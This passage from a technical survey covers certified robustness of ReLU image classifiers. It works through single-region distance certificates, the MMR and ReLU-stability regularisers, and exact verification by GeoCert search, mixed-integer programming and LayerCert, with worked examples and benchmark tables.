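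$d_D$ has no such guarantee when it is larger than $d_B$, as the two-unit network of the previous section shows. At the origin the pre-activations are $-1$ and $2$, with weight rows $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the hyperplanes are at distances 0.5 and 2 and $d_B = 0.5$. In this region $g = 1 - x_2$, which gives $d_D = 1$. Each of these normals has only one non-zero entry, so its l1 and l2 norms are equal and the certificate is 0.5 in both l2 and l-infinity. Beyond $x_1 = 0.5$ the decision boundary bends towards the origin along $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, so the true distances are $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$ in l2 and $2/3$ in l-infinity. Both are smaller than $d_D$, so using $d_D$ alone would certify a radius that contains adversarial examples.

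Requiring pixels to stay between 0 and 1 can raise the lower bound, because the nearest point of a hyperplane may violate these limits, and the nearest valid image on it is then farther away. Finding that image is a convex problem with no closed formula, but its dual has a single variable and can be solved quickly. Croce and colleagues compute all the unconstrained distances and sort them, then solve the constrained problem in that order. They stop once the smallest constrained distance found so far is below the next unconstrained one, so they can skip the constrained problem for most hyperplanes. The pixel limits raise the lower bounds by 20% on average.

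### Certificates for inputs that deserve none

The theorem certifies whatever class the network assigns, right or wrong. It also gives very large radii to some strange inputs. In the two-unit network, the point $(-100, -100)$ lies in the region where both units are off and $g$ is constant at 3. That region contains no decision boundary, and the nearest activation hyperplane is 98 away, so the point has a certified radius of 98.

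Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, prove a general version. Almost every input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region that it never leaves under further scaling, and one class wins throughout any ball that fits inside that region. The problem also appeared with ordinary images, which cannot be scaled up without limit. For one traffic-sign network, trained with extra images to recognise unfamiliar inputs, an l-infinity verifier certified unrelated photographs more readily than traffic signs.

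Certificates still give some information about whether a prediction is correct on familiar inputs. When Franco and colleagues required a small certified radius before accepting a prediction, they rejected about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. The rest of the misclassified images had valid certificates.

### The same certificate in other papers

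Two other groups derived these distances at about the same time. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, define a "simplex certificate" for l2 that equals the minimum of $d_B$ and $d_D$, for networks of any depth. They prove that the certificate is a lower bound, but not that it is exact when $d_D \le d_B$.

Their main argument for the single-region certificate is speed. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 units, it took 0.039 seconds, compared with 12.7 seconds for the fastest of three methods that bound the outputs layer by layer. They copied the competitors' times from the original papers, so part of the gap may come from different hardware. They did not compare the sizes of the certified radii, which matter more than speed, because a method that always returned zero would be fast but useless. Croce and colleagues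 compared radii on networks they had trained to have large regions. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the single-region certificate gave an average l2 radius of 0.22, while a layer-by-layer method by Wong and Kolter gave 0.69. Checking up to five neighbouring regions raised the single-region average to 0.29.

For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also propose a "decision boundary certificate" that can extend past the region's edge. The nearest adversarial example must lie on the decision hyperplane of some activation pattern, so the smallest distance to any pattern's hyperplane is a valid lower bound. Because there are too many patterns to try, they let each on-off entry take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the numerator of the distance formula easy to minimise, and replace the denominator with a product of weight-matrix norms that is at least as large. Both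 steps lower the bound. The minimum also includes patterns that no nearby input has, and the certificate is zero if the score difference can change sign anywhere among them. In their test on an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, the simplex certificate was larger than this one for every example.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute $d_B$ in l2 to certify that gradients, rather than predictions, are stable. People often explain a network's decision by its gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects a score, but this explanation is of little use if the gradient changes completely a tiny distance away. Their certificate guarantees that the gradient is constant within $d_B$ of the input, but the predicted class can still change there because a decision boundary can run through a region. In one of their networks, some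 images of a 1 and a 7 lay in the same region. Taking the minimum of $d_B$ and $d_D$ would give a robustness certificate.

Lee and colleagues handle l1 by testing whether all the corners of the ball lie in the region, which is enough because the region is convex. An l1 ball in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ corners, but an l-infinity ball has $2^n$, and they call that case intractable. The dual-norm formula avoids the corners entirely: dividing by the l1 norm of each normal takes no longer than dividing by the l2 norm. (A footnote in their paper credits Croce and colleagues with this.)

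### Why ordinary training leaves the regions small

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the class scores and not on where units switch, so a hyperplane that passes close to a training image adds nothing to the loss. But the certificate is a minimum over all hidden units, so a single close hyperplane makes it small. If the distances to 1,024 hyperplanes were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 3, for example, the smallest would be about 0.003 on average.

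For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 98% accuracy, Lee and colleagues found a median $d_B$ of 0.0006 in l2. The largest value among 10,000 test images was 0.0091, and no two of those images lay in the same region. These distances are far below the l2 radius of 0.3 at which Croce and colleagues test MNIST networks.

One response is to add layer-by-layer bounds or visit more regions, and the other is to train a network whose regions are larger where the data are.

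### The maximum margin regulariser

A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that penalises an unwanted property. The maximum margin regulariser (MMR) of Croce and colleagues penalises small values of the two distances at each training input:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = h_{\gamma_B}\big(d_B(x)\big) + h_{\gamma_D}\big(\bar d_D(x)\big), \qquad h_\gamma(d) = \max(0,\, 1 - d/\gamma).$$

The constants $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are target distances. Once a distance exceeds its target, the corresponding term is zero and no longer encourages a larger distance. The bar on $\bar d_D$ marks a signed version that uses the true class $y$ instead of the predicted one, with $f_y(x) - f_s(x)$ in the numerator. This signed distance is negative for a misclassified input, which therefore always incurs a penalty. Without the sign, the regulariser would push misclassified inputs deeper into the wrong class.

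For the two-unit network at the origin, with both targets set to 1 and A as the true class, the region term is 0.5 and the decision term is 0. Training would push the line $x_1 = 0.5$ farther from the origin.

Moving only the closest hyperplane at each step would be slow, because the next one is usually just behind it. In practice Croce and colleagues average over the $k_B$ closest activation hyperplanes and the $k_D$ closest decision hyperplanes:

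$$\frac{1}{k_B} \sum_{i \le k_B} h_{\gamma_B}\big(d_B^i(x)\big) + \frac{1}{k_D} \sum_{i \le k_D} h_{\gamma_D}\big(\bar d_D^i(x)\big),$$

where $d_B^i$ is the distance to the $i$-th closest activation hyperplane and $\bar d_D^i$ is defined likewise. They begin with $k_B$ at 10% of the hidden units and lower it to 2% during training. The targets that worked best were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius at which they later tested the network.

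The averaged version also helps other verifiers. A unit is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, and unstable units make most verifiers slow or imprecise. If every activation hyperplane of the region lies outside the ball, no unit is unstable.

Lee and colleagues also train for large regions, but they found the ratio $|z| / \|V\|_2$ awkward to optimise because it is not smooth and can grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero. Their loss instead penalises $\|V\|_2^2$ for each unit and adds a separate penalty when $|z|$ is below 1, much as a support vector machine does for a single hyperplane. The median $d_B$ on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged, and to 0.030 when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The latter is fifty times the original value, but a tenth of the 0.3 that Croce and colleagues test.

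Training scaled to larger inputs than the certificates did. When the gradient penalty was estimated from three randomly chosen pixels per step, training took only about twice as long as normal, and the same estimate worked for an 18-layer network on colour images of 299 × 299 pixels. But with roughly 270,000 inputs per image, computing $d_B$ itself required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured the stability of the gradient by sampling.

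### What the regions of MMR-trained networks could certify

The best result was on German traffic signs, where Croce and colleagues trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units using MMR. The single-region theorem alone gave the exact l2 distance for 99.97% of the test images. (Elsewhere the paper reports 12,596 of 12,630 images, or 99.73%, for what appears to be the same network.) With ordinary training, the figure for the same architecture was 1.12%. Test error was also lower with MMR, at 11.15% compared with 12.27%.

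Other datasets and architectures did much worse:

| Test images with an exact l2 distance | Ordinary training | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
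| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The certificate is exact only when the decision boundary is closer to the input than the edge of the region is. This is easier to achieve when the decision boundary is close, so a high share of exact distances doesn't show that a network is robust. The average distance to the decision boundary was 0.69 for the traffic-sign network and between 0.69 and 1.69 for the MNIST network. The single-region certificate for the MNIST network averaged 0.22, so its regions would have had to grow several times larger to reach the decision boundary.

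The failure on convolutional networks is more serious, since those are the networks people use for images. The paper doesn't explain it, but the number of units is probably a large part of the cause. The convolutional network had nearly 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, and $d_B$ is a minimum over all of them. Convolution also forces many units to share weights, so training cannot move one hyperplane without moving its copies at every other position in the image.

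Croce and colleagues also trained networks with the decision term alone, which is the more obvious choice because robustness means distance to the decision boundary. They evaluated the networks with Wong and Kolter's method, which gives lower bounds on robustness, and with an attack. Across six combinations of dataset and fully connected architecture, the full regulariser, which includes the region term, gave average lower bounds 1.4 to 5.3 times as large as the decision term alone. On traffic signs with ten hidden layers, for example, the bound was 0.64 with the region term and 0.12 without it. The distances found by the attack did not follow this pattern, and in three of the six cases they were no larger with the region term. The region term therefore mainly made robustness easier to prove, and it is much less clear that it made the networks more robust.

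The exact distances also provided a test of attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, then among the strongest for l2, overestimated the distance by at least 10% on 18.5% of the traffic-sign images and by at least 20% on 9.1% of them. The worst error was 235%. These errors are surprising because the network is affine between each of these images and its nearest adversarial example, so one projection onto a hyperplane finds that example. The attack took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 seconds for the exact method.

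### Training for stable units

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, reduce the number of unstable units directly. For each unit they compute a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ on the pre-activation over the whole ball. The unit is certainly stable if both have the same sign, which makes the product $u\ell$ positive. Their regulariser adds the term

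$$-\tanh(1 + u\ell)$$

for each unit, a smooth function that is low when $u\ell$ is positive and high when it is clearly negative.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which uses the possible range of every value in one layer to compute the widest possible range of each value in the next. These ranges are wider than the true ones, so the method counts some stable units as unstable, but it never misses an unstable one. MMR's hyperplanes are exact, but only in the region that contains the input. If one of them cuts the ball, later units have different hyperplanes on the other side. MMR does not measure those, so it can miss unstable units.

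Xiao and colleagues report results only for l-infinity. On MNIST, a strong weight on the stability term left 16% as many unstable units and made exact verification 65 times faster, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, replacing a less verifier-friendly network with a more verifier-friendly one raised the share of test images proved robust within two minutes each from 7.09% to 20.27%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The second network was probably less robust, and more images were proved robust because the verifier finished more often.

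Simpler measures accounted for much of the progress on MNIST. After adversarial training, which trains the network on examples generated by an attack, the verifier proved 19% of images robust at radius 0.1, even with an hour for each. Penalising the sum of absolute weights and then deleting weights below 0.001 raised this to 89.13% with two minutes each. Replacing units that almost never switched with a constant zero or the identity function gave 91.58%, and adding the stability term gave 94.33%. MMR combined with adversarial training reached 96.4% with the same architecture and radius.

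### Covering every l_p norm with two

Training for robustness in one norm does little for provable robustness in another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, tested a convolutional MNIST network trained for l-infinity robustness with Wong and Kolter's method. The verifier proved 95.6% of images robust at l-infinity radius 0.1 but none at l2 radius 0.3, though attacks at that l2 radius succeeded on only 2.8%.

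Their regulariser, MMR-Universal, applies the MMR penalties in l1 and l-infinity at the same time. The other norms then follow from geometry. For l2, a short calculation with dual norms shows why. For any vector $w$,

$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \le \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| = \|w\|_\infty \|w\|_1.$$

Dividing the same numerator $|w \cdot x + b|$ by each of these norms gives the hyperplane's l2, l1 and l-infinity distances. A hyperplane at l1 distance at least $\varepsilon_1$ and l-infinity distance at least $\varepsilon_\infty$ must therefore be at l2 distance at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$. Croce and Hein prove the exact value for every $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity,

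$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. Their argument is that a hyperplane that misses both the l1 ball and the l-infinity ball also misses the convex hull of the two, the smallest convex set that contains both, and this hull has room for a much larger l2 ball.

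With the paper's MNIST values, $\varepsilon_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.1$, the l2 radius is 0.316. If we knew only that the l1 and l-infinity balls contain no adversarial example, and not that the network is affine on them, the radius would be 0.105. The larger radius does not depend on the number of pixels, so it avoids the $\sqrt{n}$ loss that usually comes with changing norms. But it holds only within one region. If another verifier certifies the two balls for a network that is not affine on them, an adversarial example can still lie in their convex hull, outside both balls.

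The conversion has no advantage for a given network, since computing $d_B$ and $d_D$ directly in l2 is just as easy and never gives a smaller certified radius. It is useful in training, where penalties in two norms cover all the other norms.

### The price in accuracy

Croce and Hein compared the training methods on small networks with two convolutional layers. The table gives ordinary accuracy, VRA in l2, and VRA when an image counts only if the verifiers certify its l1, l2 and l-infinity balls. The l2 radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

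| Training | MNIST accuracy | l2 VRA | VRA, all three | CIFAR-10 accuracy | l2 VRA | VRA, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wong and Kolter, l2 | 98.9% | 93.4% | 0% | 59.8% | 50.7% | 0% |
| MMR, l2 | 97.4% | 85.7% | 0.1% | 59.1% | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| MMR and adversarial, l2 | 98.3% | 87.9% | 0.1% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 0.1% |
| MMR-Universal | 97.0% | 89.6% | 79.2% | 53.0% | 46.4% | 35.4% |

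Wong and Kolter's method, not the single-region theorem, produced all the l2 figures, which favours networks trained to do well under that method. Even so, MMR raised the number of provable images from none to many, and MMR-Universal had a higher l2 VRA than the MMR versions trained for l2 alone. On CIFAR-10, every provable network in the table lost at least 14 percentage points of accuracy, and MMR-Universal lost almost 24.

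Later work kept the aim of reducing the number of switching units more than it kept the single-region certificate. *Training provably robust models by polyhedral envelope regularization*, by Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2021), uses a method similar to MMR to enlarge a polyhedron proved free of adversarial examples, but doesn't require the network to be affine on it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still cites the 2021 paper as background on certified training. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) belongs to a line of work that replaces some ReLUs with linear functions, so that those units no longer switch anywhere. Xiao and colleagues used an early form of this idea when they replaced units that rarely switch.

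*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) also supports weight penalties. It measured how they affect the number of regions, the share of units whose state is fixed, and the time a solver needs. Penalising the sum of absolute weights made the optimisation problems faster to solve, and moderate penalties sometimes improved accuracy on new data. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the solver slower.

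Regions may also grow without any special term in the loss. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* describes earlier experiments in which training continued long after the loss was close to zero. During this extended training, the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply while robustness to attacks increased.

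## Exact search through the regions by convex programming

For most images, the nearest decision boundary lies outside the image's own activation region, so finding the exact distance means examining other regions too. Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm visits regions in order of their distance from the input. It stops when the nearest facet it has not yet crossed is a decision boundary.

### The largest ball inside a union of polyhedra

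Suppose the network assigns $x$ to class $c$, and keep only the part of each activation region where class $c$ wins. Each part is a convex polyhedron, and together the parts contain exactly the inputs of class $c$. The pointwise robustness is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside their union, which is the same as the distance from $x$ to the union's surface. (The union also ends where a pixel reaches 0 or 1, but no valid images lie beyond those limits, so that part of the surface does not count.)

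For a single polyhedron, the distances to its hyperplanes are enough to find the distance to its surface. In a union of polyhedra, most of the hyperplanes run through the interior, where crossing one changes the state of a unit but not the class. Finding the surface then requires identifying the pieces of hyperplanes that have no class-$c$ polyhedron on the other side.

The surface of a union of polyhedra is easy to find in a polyhedral complex, because two polyhedra that touch along a facet share all of it. The surface consists of the facets that belong to only one polyhedron, so deleting the shared facets from the full list leaves the surface.

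In a general union, other polyhedra can cover parts of a facet and leave the rest exposed. The construction that Jordan and colleagues use to show how bad this can get is easy to picture in three dimensions. Take a flat slab and pass ten thin walls through it at right angles to its faces. On each face, the walls look like ten strips, and if no two are parallel and no three cross at one place, they divide the face into $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ exposed pieces. The slab and walls have only 22 constraints between them, but these two faces alone contribute 112 pieces to the surface. In $n$ dimensions with $k - 1$ walls, each face of the slab has

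$$1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \binom{k-1}{j}$$

pieces, which is where the earlier figure of about $k^{n-1}$ comes from.

ReLU networks avoid this problem because their regions form a complex. But a network can have a vast number of regions, so listing all of them and deleting the shared facets is rarely practical.

### Searching outward with a priority queue

GeoCert builds the union one polyhedron at a time, starting from the one that contains $x$. It stores facets in a priority queue, a list from which a program always removes ("pops") the item with the smallest value. Here the value is the facet's distance from $x$. Jordan and colleagues compare the procedure to Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths:

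1. Compute the distance from $x$ to each facet of its own polyhedron, including any facets on a decision boundary, and put them all in the queue.
2. Pop the nearest facet.
3. If it lies on a decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, flip the unit that switches there to get the activation pattern on the other side. If the search has already visited that region, go back to step 2.
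5. If the region is new, mark it as visited, add its facets and their distances to the queue, and go back to step 2.

When the search pops a facet at distance $d$ from $x$, no decision boundary closer than $d$ can lie in a region that the search has not opened. For any input $y$ outside the visited polyhedra, the straight line from $x$ to $y$ leaves their union through a facet on its surface. That facet is either still in the queue or the one just popped, so it is at least $d$ from $x$, and $y$ is at least as far away. Every input closer than $d$ therefore lies in a visited polyhedron, where class $c$ wins. If the popped facet is a decision boundary, it also contains a point at distance exactly $d$ where another class ties with $c$, so $d$ is the pointwise robustness.

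The same argument shows that every popped distance is a certified radius, even if the search never finishes. To certify only a radius $\varepsilon$, the search can stop as soon as a popped distance reaches $\varepsilon$. But to find the exact distance, it has to open every region that comes closer to $x$ than the nearest decision boundary, even if only a small corner of the region is that close.

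### One convex program per facet

The distance to a facet can be larger than the distance to its hyperplane, because the nearest point of the hyperplane may lie outside the facet. Write the polyhedron as the set of all $z$ with $Az \le h$, and let the facet lie on the hyperplane $a_i \cdot z = h_i$, where $a_i$ is a row of $A$. For l2, the squared distance is the solution of

$$\min_v \sum_j v_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x+v) \le h, \quad a_i \cdot (x+v) = h_i.$$

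This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. For l-infinity, an extra variable $t$ bounds the change to every pixel:

$$\min_{t,\,v} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad -t \le v_j \le t \text{ for all } j, \quad A(x+v) \le h, \quad a_i \cdot (x+v) = h_i.$$

Here the objective is also linear, so this is a linear program. Both kinds of program are convex and solvable in polynomial time. If no $v$ satisfies the constraints, the hyperplane contributes no facet to this polyhedron and the search skips it.

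Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary within one region is thus the easy part. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this in terms of algebraic geometry by assigning the decision boundary in each ReLU region a Euclidean distance degree of 1, which means that the equations for the nearest point have only one solution. Boundaries defined by higher-degree polynomials can have many solutions to compare. With ReLUs, the difficulty comes from the number of regions and the way their boundary pieces fit together.

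Each program is easy, but solving many of them takes time. A network with $N$ hidden units can require up to $N$ programs for each region, and for MNIST each program has 784 variables. GeoCert avoids many of these programs by using an upper bound $U$ on the pointwise robustness. Facets farther away than $U$ cannot affect the result, so the search can skip any hyperplane that misses the ball of radius $U$. Checking this takes one pass over the hyperplane's coefficients. If bounds on a unit's pre-activation show that the unit cannot switch inside the ball, the search can skip all of that unit's hyperplanes.

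The distance from $x$ to any adversarial example can serve as $U$. Jordan and colleagues run a gradient attack from many random starting points near $x$, then use binary search along the line from $x$ to each adversarial example to find a closer one. A loose $U$ slows the search but doesn't affect its correctness, so the attack doesn't need to find the nearest adversarial example. When a decision-boundary facet enters the queue, its distance from $x$ may lower $U$ further.

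### The search on the two-unit network

The two-unit network from earlier sections has $g(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2)$ and assigns the origin to class A. In the region around the origin, $g = 1 - x_2$. An l2 search puts three facets in the queue:

- $x_1 = 0.5$, at distance 0.5
- the decision boundary $x_2 = 1$, at distance 1
- $x_2 = -2$, at distance 2

The search pops $x_1 = 0.5$ first. This isn't a decision boundary, so the search opens the region on the other side, where both units are on. That region adds two facets. One is the decision boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, whose nearest point to the origin is $(0.8, 0.4)$ at distance $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.894$. The other is the part of $x_2 = -2$ with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 2, whose nearest point is $(0.5, -2)$ at distance 2.06. The search pops the decision boundary next, at distance 0.894, and ends after visiting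 two of the four regions.

The l-infinity search takes the same steps. The facet at $x_1 = 0.5$ is again at distance 0.5, but the nearest point of $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is now $(2/3, 2/3)$, where both coordinates change by the same amount, so the exact distance is $2/3$.

If the search had stopped at the first decision boundary it computed instead of the first it popped, it would have returned 1 in both norms, which is too large.

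### Adding the score lead to the priority

Ordering facets by distance alone makes the search grow equally in all directions, including those in which the network becomes more confident of class $c$. Jordan and colleagues also give a priority that takes the scores into account. Let $g_j(y) = f_c(y) - f_j(y)$ be the lead of class $c$ over class $j$ at $y$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz bound on $g_j$, a number such that moving a distance $s$ changes $g_j$ by at most $L_j s$. Class $j$ then cannot catch up with $c$ within distance $g_j(y)/L_j$ of $y$. The new priority of a point is

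$$\phi(y) = \|y - x\| + \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(y)}{L_j},$$

and the priority of a facet is the smallest value of $\phi$ on it. The first term is the distance from $x$ to $y$, and the second is a lower bound on the remaining distance to a decision boundary. Route planners use the same idea in A* search, which adds a lower bound on the remaining distance to the distance already travelled.

The search is still exact because $\phi$ never decreases along a straight line away from $x$. Moving one unit away raises the first term by 1 and lowers the second by at most 1. The earlier proof that facets pop in increasing order uses only this property of distance, so it also applies to $\phi$. On a decision boundary, the lead over some class is zero and the priority equals the distance, so the first decision-boundary facet to pop is the nearest.

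At $x$, the first term is zero, and $\phi(x)$ is a lower bound on the pointwise robustness. When the bounds $L_j$ come from Fast-Lip, a fast incomplete method by Weng and colleagues, $\phi(x)$ is Fast-Lip's certified radius. GeoCert therefore starts from the Fast-Lip bound instead of zero, and the bound only grows as the search continues.

In the two-unit network, $g = 1$ at the origin and the steepest gradient of $g$ is $(-2, -1)$, with length $\sqrt{5}$, so the l2 search starts with a lower bound of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$. On the facet $x_1 = 0.5$, the priority is smallest at $(0.5, 0.25)$, where the distance from the origin is 0.559 and $g/\sqrt{5}$ is 0.335. Their sum is 0.894, so popping the first facet already gives a lower bound equal to the exact distance. The priority of the facet $x_2 = -2$ rises from 2 to 3.34, because $g = 3$ there and the decision boundary must be at least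 $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$ away.

The minimum over classes makes $\phi$ nonconvex, so each facet needs a separate program for every rival class. Jordan and colleagues also describe a variant that assigns priorities to regions instead of facets. It needs a feasibility check for each constraint but only one optimisation per rival class. In tests on 50 images, the Lipschitz priority reduced the average number of regions visited from 25.6 to 15.3 for a network with 40 hidden units that separates 1s from 7s, and from 90.3 to 27.5 for the same architecture trained on all ten digits.

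### Mixed-integer programming

The main rival exact method is mixed-integer programming (MIP), which also uses linear constraints but allows some variables to take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues use such variables for the on-off states of the ReLU units. For a unit $y = \max(0, z)$ with known bounds $\ell \le z \le u$, where $\ell$ is negative and $u$ is positive, they add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

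$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u a, \qquad y \le z - \ell(1 - a).$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0, and the second requires $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y = z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$. These are the two states of a ReLU. If a unit's bounds show that it is stable, meaning that its output is always 0 or always $z$, it does not need the variable $a$. The rest of the network is already linear. Another constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as $c$, and the solver searches for the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints.

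MIP solvers use branch and bound. They first let each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary convex program whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If any $a$ is fractional in the solution, the solver picks one and solves two branches, one with $a = 0$ and one with $a = 1$. It discards a branch whose lower bound is larger than the distance to an adversarial example it has already found. Discarding a single branch with only a few units fixed can rule out many activation regions, while GeoCert has to examine the nearby regions one by one.

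The speed of this method depends heavily on the bounds $\ell$ and $u$. Tjeng and colleagues start with fast interval arithmetic and solve linear programs for tighter bounds only when a unit might still turn out to be stable. For a convolutional MNIST network at l-infinity radius 0.1, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of just the ball, and to 4,598 seconds when they replaced $\ell$ and $u$ with a symmetric pair $-M$ and $M$, as several earlier verifiers had done.

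The number of unstable units predicts the running time of solver-based verification better than the total number of neurons does. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks that each had 4,804 units but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 possibly unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds, and the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified robustness, still describes the computation as growing with the number of neurons and rules out solver-based verification for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

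The l2 norm leaves the encoding of the ReLUs unchanged but makes the objective quadratic, as it does in GeoCert. Each branch then needs a quadratic program instead of a linear one, and the solver has to support mixed-integer quadratic programming. According to the documentation page *Single Image*, MIPVerify, the verifier that grew out of this work, accepts l1 and l-infinity with any supported solver but l2 only with solvers of this kind. For the yes-or-no task, an l2 ball needs a quadratic constraint, while an l-infinity ball needs only a pair of linear limits on each pixel.

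### GeoCert against MIP

Jordan and colleagues compared the methods on fully connected networks trained to separate 1s from 7s. 40NetBin has two hidden layers of 20 units, and 70NetBin has hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units. The reported averages are over 128 images in the preprint and 1,000 in the published paper.

| Network, norm and version | Fast-Lip bound | Exact distance | GeoCert time | MIP time |
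|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40NetBin, l2, preprint | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 40NetBin, l2, published | 1.124 | 1.533 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s |
| 40NetBin, l-infinity, published | 0.116 | 0.190 | 4.9 s | 0.8 s |
| 70NetBin, l2, published | 0.905 | 1.414 | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 70NetBin, l-infinity, published | 0.092 | 0.175 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |

GeoCert and MIP find the same distances, as exact methods should, and MIP is faster in every comparison. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the preprint and the published paper differ widely for 40NetBin in l2, and a few slow images can dominate an average over 128. Switching from l-infinity to l2 slowed MIP more than GeoCert on both networks. On 40NetBin in the published version, for example, MIP took 5.6 times as long in l2 as in l-infinity, and GeoCert took 1.4 times as long.

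Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second per image. On 40NetBin its l2 bound was 82% of the exact distance in the preprint and 73% in the published paper, and the exact methods take several seconds to close that gap. Attacks were less accurate on these networks. GeoCert's average l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example was 31.6% smaller than the average distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

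GeoCert looks better when neither method has time to finish. Jordan and colleagues gave each method five minutes per image on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units and reported the l2 lower bounds for five random images:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.782 | 1.319 | 1.501 | 1.975 | 1.871 |
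| GeoCert | 2.251 | 1.356 | 1.620 | 2.499 | 2.402 |

GeoCert has the largest bound each time, between 3% and 28% above the Fast-Lip bound it starts from. But the comparison puts MIP at a disadvantage, because the MIP verifier tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not have reported 2.251 even if it had come close to certifying 4. A solver that minimises the distance directly also has a valid lower bound at every moment from its unfinished branches. Tjeng and colleagues describe stopping early in this way when they compute bounds on single units. The five-minute test did not use this approach, so it shows that GeoCert's early bounds are good, but not that they are better than the best MIP could do.

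NeurIPS reviewers praised the originality of Jordan and colleagues' approach, but one was not convinced by the evidence that it was tractable for deep networks. Another objected that 128 images were too few and that every network was trained in the ordinary way to distinguish only two digits. The published version answers only the first objection. GeoCert has also been used outside robustness research. *FairProof* (2024) uses it to compute l2 robustness when certifying the fairness of neural networks. Its version begins by computing all of the network's regions, which loses the main advantage of searching outward.

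### LayerCert: searching one layer at a time

GeoCert treats the regions as a generic polyhedral complex and does not use the layers that produced them. LayerCert, by Lim and colleagues, searches through *partial* activation patterns, which give the on-off states for only the first $l$ layers. These patterns form the hierarchy of parent and child regions described earlier, and two patterns are siblings if they have the same parent.

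Each item in LayerCert's queue contains a partial pattern, the distance from $x$ to its region, and the region's nearest point. When the search pops a pattern that does not yet cover all layers, it does two things:

- It moves down a level. The child that contains the region's nearest point is exactly as far from $x$ as its parent, so the child enters the queue with the same distance and needs no new program.
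- It moves sideways. For each sibling that differs in one unit of the current layer and is not already in the queue, the search solves a program for the distance to the shared facet.

When the search pops a full pattern, it computes the distance to any decision boundary in that region and lowers $U$ if the boundary is closer. It also moves to siblings in the last layer. It stops once the next distance in the queue is at least $U$. Lim and colleagues prove that the search, like GeoCert, reaches full patterns in order of distance and so returns the same answer.

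The smallest example shows where the savings come from. The network has two inputs, first-layer units that switch at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, and one second-layer unit with pre-activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$. The first layer divides the plane into four quadrants. The second-layer unit splits three of them in two but does not cut the quadrant where both inputs are negative, which makes seven regions. The decision boundary is so far from $x = (-1, -1.25)$ that both methods visit all seven.

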